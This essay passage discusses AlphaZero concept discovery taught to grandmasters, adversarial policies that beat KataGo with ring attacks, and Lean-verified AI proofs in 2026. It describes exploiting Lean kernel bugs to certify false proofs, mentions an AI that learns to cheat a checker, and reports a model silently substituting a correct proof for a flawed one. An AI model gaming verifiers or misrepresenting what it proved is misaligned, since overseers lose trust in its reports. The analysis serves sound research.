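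Predictors also need to make guesses without the explanation as a baseline, since they may already know how the AI is likely to answer. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a language model as the predictor, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that one network could learn to write in a code that another network can read but people cannot. A model's successful predictions would then show that the text contains information about the system, but people would have to make some of the predictions to test whether they can use that information.

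## AlphaZero and KataGo: teachable concepts and a hidden weakness

Asking people to predict a system's behaviour can test an explanation only if someone has written one. People can also learn a strategy from worked examples alone, and researchers can then check whether the learners do better on new problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is also far stronger than any person, but it misjudges a kind of position that amateurs can handle.

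### What machines know and people don't

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe the problem with two overlapping sets. H contains the concepts and knowledge people have, and M contains those machines have. M ∩ H is the part they share, H − M is the part only people have, and M − H is the part only machines have. Been Kim, one of the researchers, had drawn these sets as a diagram in an earlier talk.

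Their best-known example from M − H is the 37th move that AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, played in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, a top Go professional. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators, and turned out to be very strong.

Schut and colleagues argue that most research on the insides of AI systems looks only at M ∩ H and tries to force the rest of M into it. Earlier work on AlphaZero largely fits this description. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could predict many known chess concepts from the program's internal activity, although the program had never seen a human game. That is a discovery about M ∩ H, but probes find only concepts that someone thought to look for.

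A more recent study hints at how much such probes might miss. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts such as control of the centre in a different chess program, a grandmaster-level transformer. They detected the concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. They believe the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. These layers may also hold the same concepts in a form that is harder to detect, or may no longer need them once the program has nearly selected a move.

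### Finding a concept without naming it

In work first released in 2023, Schut and colleagues wanted a method that doesn't start from human concepts. They used the search by which AlphaZero chooses a move. A neural network judges positions, and the search uses those judgements to explore possible continuations, ending with a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. If a concept motivates the preferred line, something in the network's activity should distinguish that line from the others.

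They represent a concept as a list of numbers, v, with one entry for each number in the activity of a chosen layer. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present in a position with activity z. The preferred line must score at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activity t moves into the preferred and rejected lines, and T is the length of the line. Many lists meet this condition, so the researchers choose the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most entries to zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, so computers can reliably find the best solution.

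A list of zeros would also meet the condition as written, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some minimum margin. Suppose the margin is 1, the activity has only three numbers, and the lines are two moves long.

| Moves ahead | Activity, preferred line | Activity, rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 7, 1 | 5, 5, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 8, 2 | 2, 5, 6 |

The smallest solution is v = (0, 0.5, 0). With it, the preferred line scores 3.5 and 4, and the rejected line scores 2.5 both times. Only the second number in the activity affects these scores, so it is the candidate for the concept. In the two layers that Schut and colleagues used, the activity has 16,384 numbers rather than three.

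To narrow down the solutions, they added more rejected lines that branch off later. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the inequality. They also limited the search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, the later one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move. Any idea that separates those versions is one AlphaZero learned late, so it is probably not elementary.

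In one of their examples, White's queen and rooks are lined up against Black's king, which is exposed on the right-hand side of the board. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, a rook capture on h5. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen back to White's first row to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to prepare, but according to AlphaZero's calculations it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

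If the line starting with Rxh5 is among the rejected ones, the score from v must be higher after Qc1 and at each later step of the regrouping than at the same point in the attack. If v met this condition in only one position, it might reflect some peculiarity of that position. The researchers therefore looked for other positions where v separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one, and called these positions prototypes. They describe the idea behind Qc1 and related moves as, roughly, manoeuvres that span the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

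### Two filters

Most of the lists found this way are useless for teaching because they represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways.

To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's prototypes. They trained this student on the final version's choices in some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. For those that remained, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play training.

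Students trained on prototypes improved more than the control students, even when tested on random positions. Training on prototypes therefore improved general chess skill, and only part of the improvement was specific to the concept.

To test for novelty, the researchers ran thousands of positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. They extracted the main patterns of activity for each set and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed its list better than the grandmasters' patterns did, regardless of how many patterns were used. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both filters.

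The novelty test compares games, so an idea that grandmasters know can look new if they rarely get to use it, perhaps because their opponents prevent it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, because a complex chess idea is nearly always related to an older one.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles of some kind, then tried to learn the concepts. In the first phase, each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, and the puzzles were assigned to phases at random. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

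| Grandmaster | Before | After | Before, per cent | After, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38 | 47 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 25 | 47 |

All four improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5 and retreats to e3 only after Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6. The detour seems to waste a move. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a loss of three points by the usual count. White still has the better position because the pawn's move to h6 has left Black's king vulnerable, and White would be losing if the pawn had stayed where it was. The grandmaster solved none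 of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

A strong player would know every part of that plan, including the idea of provoking a weakness, but the combination surprised the grandmaster. At least some of M − H may therefore consist of human ideas combined in ways that people avoid out of habit. Schut and colleagues suspect this too, and point out that AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board than people do.

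The evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts is encouraging but limited. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, but their standard error of 0.12 can't be right. Eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The reported figure would make chance a very unlikely explanation for the gain. With a standard error of 0.3 or more, the gain may still be statistically significant, but a simpler calculation gives only modest evidence against chance. If the ten scores that changed had each been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5 per cent of the time.

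A bigger gap is that the grandmasters, unlike the student networks, had no control condition. They might have improved because they had practised the format, or because they learned from AlphaZero's solutions to expect quiet, odd-looking moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but reply that players at this level look for such moves anyway. That is plausible, but the student networks' gains on random positions show that networks can learn more from a set of prototypes than the concept it represents. The researchers could have separated the two effects by showing some players solutions for unrelated concepts before the final test. Each grandmaster also studied different concepts, so nobody can compare two players on the same puzzles.

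### What teaching can test

Despite these problems, the experiment can measure whether people have learned something that carries over to new cases, which the methods in earlier sections could not. They have if they solve new puzzles better after seeing examples and a control group doesn't. This test doesn't require anyone to name AlphaZero's idea or judge whether an explanation of it sounds right.

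The players may not have learned exactly what AlphaZero uses, though. A player who concludes "bring the queen back when the attack has stalled" could find Qc1 and several similar moves for a reason that has no counterpart in the network. As with Claude's account of carrying, a better test would include cases where the two differ, in this case positions where the player's rule and AlphaZero lead to different moves. Researchers would need a causal intervention on the direction v to find out whether AlphaZero relies on it.

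A test based on teaching also misses ideas that can't be taught. The first filter keeps only the ideas that another network can learn from examples, and the grandmasters then improved on eight of the 13 they saw. We can't tell from the failed lessons whether the other five were too difficult, badly illustrated, or accidents of the method with no idea behind them.

Professional Go offers evidence of learning on a larger scale, outside any experiment. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures "tension" in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another; when it is high, one move can affect several areas at once. It was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008 and peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's breakthrough. It then levelled off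 well above its earlier stable level, close to the level in games played by Leela Zero, a strong Go program.

Cerioli and colleagues conclude that players have learned from the machines to handle more complicated positions. The timing only partly supports this, because tension began rising years before AlphaGo, when Go programs were much weaker, and many other things about professional Go changed over those decades. Random moves produced even more tension for most of the game, so high tension alone isn't a sign of skill. But the professionals' play didn't become random, and changes in simple habits, such as how far from the last move they play, don't seem to explain the rise.

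### Concepts that nobody could learn

Some machine concepts might be impossible to teach. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a machine concept alien if nobody can effectively translate it into human concepts, however much effort or explanation goes into it. M − H also contains concepts that people could learn but haven't yet, so alien concepts are only part of it.

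Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts as both untranslatable and fundamentally incomprehensible to people, which leaves it unclear whether a concept is alien if a person could learn it from examples but not translate it. The idea behind Qc1 may be such a concept, since it is hard to label but may be teachable. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe AlphaZero's chess concepts as "alien, but learnable", which would be a contradiction if alien meant incomprehensible.

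If AI systems relied heavily on alien concepts, research that explains those systems to people would be unlikely to succeed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore think the field rests on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of a suitable class, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, people can understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that either form is true, and they leave it to others to define the suitable class.

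The AlphaZero study is only modest evidence for the conjecture. If the grandmasters did learn, some concepts in M − H are not alien. But the method discards any concept it can't teach, so it can't find alien ones, and we can't infer much from its successes about how many exist. Refuting the conjecture would also be hard, because a concept that four champions fail to learn in a few sessions might be learnable with a better teacher or more time.

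Even the weak form depends on how "most" is measured. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variation in behaviour that people can account for. In chess, a good player can explain the great majority of AlphaZero's moves, such as recapturing a piece or getting out of check. Moves like Qc1 are rare, but a few of them may decide the game. Explaining 95 per cent of the moves could therefore leave out most of what makes AlphaZero stronger than a grandmaster.

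### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that people should coin words for machine concepts they have no name for. Chess players did something similar when they named forks and pins, which saved them from describing the pattern each time. A useful new word is general enough to apply in many situations, specific enough to be informative, and easy to combine with existing words.

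A new word could also make researchers slower to see human concepts in machines. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call what it tracks "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. The new label addresses the preference for familiar labels described in the previous section, although a researcher could still read "sentiment_M" as just "sentiment".

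As a proof of concept, researchers added new words to a language model. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, so they could train the list for each new word and leave the rest of the model unchanged. One word stood for a human concept of answer length, and putting it in a prompt produced answers of the desired length. Another stood for a human concept of variety, and it produced more varied answers. A third, "good_M", stood for the model's own concept of a good answer, which people could study by reading the answers the word produced.

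Only the third word carries a concept from the machine to people, which is the direction that matters for understanding an unfamiliar strategy. But Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. Someone who uses "good_M" still has to work out its meaning from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves, though that person can ask for new examples at any time.

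Their title also claims more than they argue. They accept that existing words might be able to describe any machine concept, if the description were long and clumsy enough. They argue that people could hardly think or talk with such descriptions, just as discussing houses would be tiresome without the word "house". That is a good reason to coin words, but it leaves open whether any concept is truly out of reach.

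### How KataGo loses

KataGo's weakness belongs in H − M, the set of things that people know and machines don't. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by occupying its last liberty. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, and judging which groups are alive is a basic skill.

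KataGo learned Go mostly by playing against itself, and many professionals and amateurs use it to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

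The researchers' first adversary exploited a technicality by getting KataGo to end the game when it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. After they blocked this trick, a new adversary found a more interesting weakness. The adversary lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group, usually around a few of the adversary's own stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo fails to defend the ring in time, although a human player would see the danger.

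The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97 per cent of the games. At ten million visits, when a move can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

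The adversary is a poor Go player that even amateurs beat, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the end, and often until one move before it lost the ring, so anyone relying on that estimate would have had no warning.

People could easily follow the adversary's strategy. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and used the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, in one case after giving it a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have since used the same strategy to beat several other leading Go programs.

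KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Strong players rarely have a reason to build or surround such rings, so even thousands of ordinary games against experts hardly test for it. An examiner who chose test positions from people's mistakes would probably have missed it too.

### Possible causes and attempted repairs

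KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network determines whether a group is alive with a local method that doesn't extend to large groups. As a simplified example, suppose each stone passes a count of liberties to the next stone in the group. The count stops at the end of an ordinary chain, but in a ring it can go round again and include the same liberties twice. A ring with four liberties would then appear to have eight, and KataGo would rate it as safe without a defensive move.

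This is only an illustration, and Wang and colleagues did not work out the network's method. But they compared positions that differ by a single stone, which either completes the ring or breaks it. The network's activity in the two cases was similar up to layer 25 but clearly different in a few parts of layer 26, which may be where the misjudgement arises.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. The first was Wu's, who had begun to include positions with rings in KataGo's training in December 2022. The versions trained this way defended well against the original adversary. Second, Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it. Third, they trained a Go program that used a transformer, which can relate distant points directly,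 instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. They then trained new adversaries against each repaired program.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| Same program | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91 |
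| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| Same program | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81 |
| Same program | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4 |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78 |

The repairs worked well against any attack the program had trained on, and after nine rounds one new adversary could hardly win once KataGo searched more deeply. But each program still lost to some new adversary, and most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. To a person the variations look nearly alike and are about equally easy to defend against, but the program seemed to need separate training for each.

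The "gift" attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo gives up two stones for no benefit and would then need to recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids.

Since the transformer lost too, Tseng and colleagues rule out the convolutional network as the cause and suspect training by self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent who tries to form a ring, so its training never exposes the flaw in how it judges groups there. The idea of a local method could still be right, because a transformer trained on similar games could learn a similar shortcut even though its design would allow a better method.

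The newest KataGo network in these tests, from May 2024, still had the weakness after a year and a half of extra training on ring positions. The tests don't show whether later versions have it.

### A missing concept or a local fault

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent a feature, the ring, that amateurs easily learn. That may go slightly too far, because the network's activity in layer 26 does change when one stone breaks the ring. The network represents some difference between the two positions, but its assessment of whether the group is in danger is wrong.

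One could defend KataGo on the grounds that experts have blind spots too. Before their lessons, the four grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in only a quarter of the puzzles, and no one would infer that they don't understand chess. In both cases, researchers had searched for positions that cause trouble. No person has ever faced an opponent that could practise indefinitely against a frozen copy of them, and such an opponent might well find strange weaknesses in a champion.

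KataGo's failure is more severe than the grandmasters', though. A grandmaster who misses Qc1 plays a reasonable move that gives away an advantage. KataGo loses a large part of the board while rating itself almost certain to win, in a position where a beginner's knowledge of liberties would be enough to prevent the loss. A person would probably learn from such a loss after a game or two. A fixed copy of KataGo can't learn between games, so it is fairer to compare the person with the retrained versions, which did learn, but mostly about the rings they had seen.

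That narrow learning is better evidence than the original defeats that KataGo lacks a concept. Someone who knows that any group without liberties is captured doesn't need a new lesson for a longer ring. KataGo's evaluation of groups appears to be a very good approximation that covers nearly all the positions strong players reach, but it fails outside them.

The weakness also doesn't look like an auxiliary factor by Millière and Rathkopf's criterion. If Wu's suggestion is right, KataGo misjudges rings by the same method that lets it judge ordinary groups well. More search reduces the losses, just as extra time might help a player who can't see a danger at a glance, but the search relies on the same faulty judgements.

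KataGo still understands much about Go that no person does, even though it grasps one elementary matter less well than an amateur. These two facts conflict only if understanding a game is all or nothing. How much the fault should count against KataGo's competence depends partly on how widely a strategy has to work, a question covered in the later comparison of positions.

Researchers could also test whether the fault is confined to a few parts of the network. They could copy the activity of the suspicious parts of layer 26 from a position with a broken ring into the matching position with a complete ring, and see whether KataGo's judgement changes. They would need to repeat this with rings of many sizes. If the same few parts controlled the judgement every time, a targeted repair might work where extra training had not. If the parts involved varied with the size of the ring, the network would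 have no single representation of a ring to repair.

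## Machine-checked proofs too long for anyone to read

People can judge an unfamiliar strategy in chess or Go only by testing it, and a program can win thousands of games and still have a serious fault, as KataGo did. Mathematics allows a stricter test because a computer can check every step of a proof, so people can know that a result is right even if none of them can follow the reasoning.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of a standard formula that predicts about 37.6 billion primes in the first trillion whole numbers and misses by only 38,262. The hypothesis implies that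 this error never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which for a trillion is a million.

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of code rather than as an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It passed the check, so the hypothesis is now a theorem.

Lean can only show that the statement in the code is true. We need different evidence to determine whether that statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, whether any person understands why it is true, and whether Claude does.

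### How Lean checks a proof

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* describes Lean's two layers. A large outer layer turns what a person or an AI has written, shortcuts included, into a long proof in a very simple language. A small program called the kernel then checks that proof step by step, regardless of whether a step came from an expert, a lucky guess or Claude. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts balance without knowing the business. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel "untrusted search".

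The kernel works by comparing types. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, the proof that every multiple of 4 is even is a function that takes numbers n and k with n = 4k and must return a number m with n = 2m. Returning m = 2k works, because 2 × 2k is 4k. If the author had written m = 3k, the two sides of n = 2m would not match and the kernel would reject the proof. The Riemann proof needs vastly more comparisons of the same kind.

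On 21 November, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof. They said they had "full confidence" in it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the non-profit that develops Lean endorsed the statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks, which ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* summarises. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A rebuild on an isolated machine exactly reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof.

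The kernel is software too, and it has had bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian's excerpt of the developers' account, explains that Lean accepted the proof because of a flaw in the kernel. An independently written kernel called nanoda did not have this flaw. But according to Lean's release notes, Kumar could also get a false proof past an older version of nanoda by exploiting an unrelated bug.

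Agreement between two kernels therefore does not rule out cheating by a person, or by an AI that has learned to cheat. Each additional kernel makes cheating harder, because a false proof would have to exploit a different bug in every one. Several kernels in different programming languages accepted the Riemann proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

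Faults outside the kernel are easier to spot. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean split text. Lean could evaluate the same piece in two ways, one giving an empty string and the other the whole text. This contradiction let the researchers "prove" anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem, in a few lines. But the trick added a fourth axiom to the list that Lean prints for each theorem, and the list for the Riemann proof has only the usual three.

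Human review is a weaker check than machine verification. Xataka reports that twelve referees spent four years on a 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres and ended up 99 per cent sure it was correct. On truth alone, a machine-checked proof that nobody has read is probably better supported than most proofs that people have read.

### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

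Lean confirms that the code proves the statement written in it, but people have to judge whether that statement expresses the famous problem correctly. If the author of a formal version meant to exclude a few harmless special cases but accidentally excluded every possible counterexample, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines.

For the Riemann hypothesis, this risk is very low. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement that people wrote for Mathlib well before the proof existed. The statement is that any complex number where the zeta function is zero has real part ½, leaving aside the negative even numbers and the number 1. Riemann's version also excludes the negative even numbers. The number 1 is excluded for a technical reason, because Mathlib gives every function a value everywhere and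 zeta is really infinite there. The statement fits on one line, so experts could read it carefully, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.

Other cases are less clear. In October OpenAI said that one of its models had solved part of another famous prize problem by proving the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit argues that the model proved only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem excludes that form unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. If Woit is right, the code could be flawless and still not solve that part of the problem. His follow-up, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, notes that the physicists who assessed the material mainly checked whether the code agreed with OpenAI's written claims.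 That wouldn't answer his objection that those claims don't match the problem.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has a different kind of mismatch. In September the company announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. It released a 166-page paper and Lean code that was supposed to formalise it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two and found that they contain different arguments.

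One of their examples concerns a lemma that limits how sharply a function can vary. To control m derivatives of the function, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the code uses m + 5, which gives a weaker result. The two proofs also sum different infinite series. The extra derivative probably matters little, because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. The difference in the second example is more fundamental, since the paper and the code give different bounds for a term involving pressure and reach them by substantially different methods.

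Bastounis and colleagues explain that an AI translating a proof into Lean keeps revising its version until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process checks whether the reasoning has stayed the same. They tested this on the school-level problem of showing that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the original gives 1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put this proof into Lean, it returned a valid one based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who took the successful check as support for the written proof would have been misled.

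According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's argument is wrong either. The theorem is proved, but Lean has not checked the argument that people are trying to learn from. The paper may be a plausible explanation of the checked proof, but it isn't a faithful one.

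### Whether people understand why it is true

Alpöge says he is not yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out. He based his description of them on a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thinks that the proof is almost certainly correct but that no human understands it yet, ENTER.CO reports.

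People do know where the approach comes from. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the task is to find an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation. He constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most ten solutions. To show that a zero repeats, Stepanov used derivatives, which have no direct counterpart for whole numbers. According to Alpöge's note, the new proof replaces them with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Someone who has read this far could repeat the plan but couldn't explain why the chain can replace derivatives.

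A harder test would be to ask where the proof would fail if applied to a false statement. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has much the same symmetry as zeta but has zeros in places the Riemann hypothesis rules out for zeta. A proof that relied on the symmetry alone would also apply to their function, where its conclusion is false. Someone who understands why the Riemann hypothesis is true should be able to point to a step that works for zeta and fails for their function. Finding a shorter proof or using the idea to solve a new problem would also be good evidence of understanding. Researchers used new problems to test the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves.

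Using a theorem is not evidence of understanding its proof. In October, OpenAI released a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns geometric shapes defined by polynomial equations. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report from late November, gives the reaction of the number theorist Dongryul Kim. He was glad to have the result, which had spared him several technical difficulties in his own work, but he doubted that anyone yet understood the proof. He could use the result because his work needs only the statement.

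The number of lines is a poor guide to how hard a proof is to understand. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, mentions a name for the ratio between the length of a formal proof and that of the human version, the de Bruijn factor. It can be enormous. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that AI agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. That is roughly 2,100 lines a page. At the same rate, the Riemann proof would fill about 8,100 pages. (Alpöge's note mentions a draft of more than 250,000 pages, but he later apologised for a joke about that figure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026).)

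Mathematicians can use the Stacks Project despite its length because people wrote it for other people, in small results that build on one another. The Navier–Stokes paper is far shorter and has taught them much less. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper "is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

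### AI proofs that people did absorb

Some AI results have been much easier for people to understand. In early November a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much less of its data a quantum computer needs to read than an ordinary computer. The startup's system used an unreleased Anthropic model. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote that month that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. In October OpenAI published a method for multiplying two large n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Outside researchers have since proved for themselves that it works, as Andreas Maier reported in November. Their proofs are better evidence of understanding than any number of successful Lean checks, because the researchers had to reconstruct an argument instead of just running a checker.

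An OpenAI model had earlier found a counterexample to an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, but people did much of the work of producing a readable proof. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* quotes Cal Newport, who says that mathematicians picked the counterexample out of a long transcript of the model's reasoning, extracted the key parts and rewrote them as a shorter proof in the usual style.

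People can study a counterexample or a new method separately from the reasoning that led to it. In 1969, for example, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Anyone can confirm that it works by expanding the seven products, without knowing how Strassen came up with them. OpenAI's method is surely more complicated, but researchers could likewise start from the procedure and look for their own proof. The Riemann proof consists only of an argument, with no counterexample or method that people could study separately.

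This doesn't explain the Aaronson–Ambainis case, where the result is also a general statement. Perhaps experts could follow that proof because it was short, or because it was close to methods they already used. Time also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, since experts understood the Aaronson–Ambainis proof within weeks and still found the Hodge proof obscure after nearly two months.

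Lean code may help people understand a proof. A few years ago the mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about a difficult proof of his own. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze said that Lean had helped people find their way through the proof's "thick jungle". Readers of the Riemann proof could use Lean similarly, for instance by weakening one assumption and seeing which later steps fail. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft that explains some of the Riemann proof's methods, according to the Hong Kong site unwire.hk (2026).

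### Whether Claude understands the proof

The Lean check is very weak evidence about Claude's understanding, since the kernel would accept the same code from any source. Blind trial and error could hardly have produced 17 million lines that fit together, so Claude must have had effective ways of choosing steps. But it could have chosen each step well without any overall idea of why the proof works.

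Claude's contribution to the theta lifts suggests more than that, because the length of the chain matters to the whole argument. The method also proves a more general version of the hypothesis that covers a family of functions related to zeta. Both points are tentative, because most of what people know about who contributed what comes from Alpöge, who has not yet mastered Claude's parts.

Davenport and Heilbronn's function would make a good test for Claude too. An evaluator could ask Claude which step of the proof fails for that function, then try to adapt the Lean code to the function and see where the kernel rejects it. The evaluator wouldn't have to follow the proof or judge whether Claude's answer sounds sensible. Claude would pass only by naming the right step, however well or badly it wrote the answer. Claude could still have read the correct answer somewhere, because specialists know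 the function well, so the evaluator would need several altered versions of the problem.

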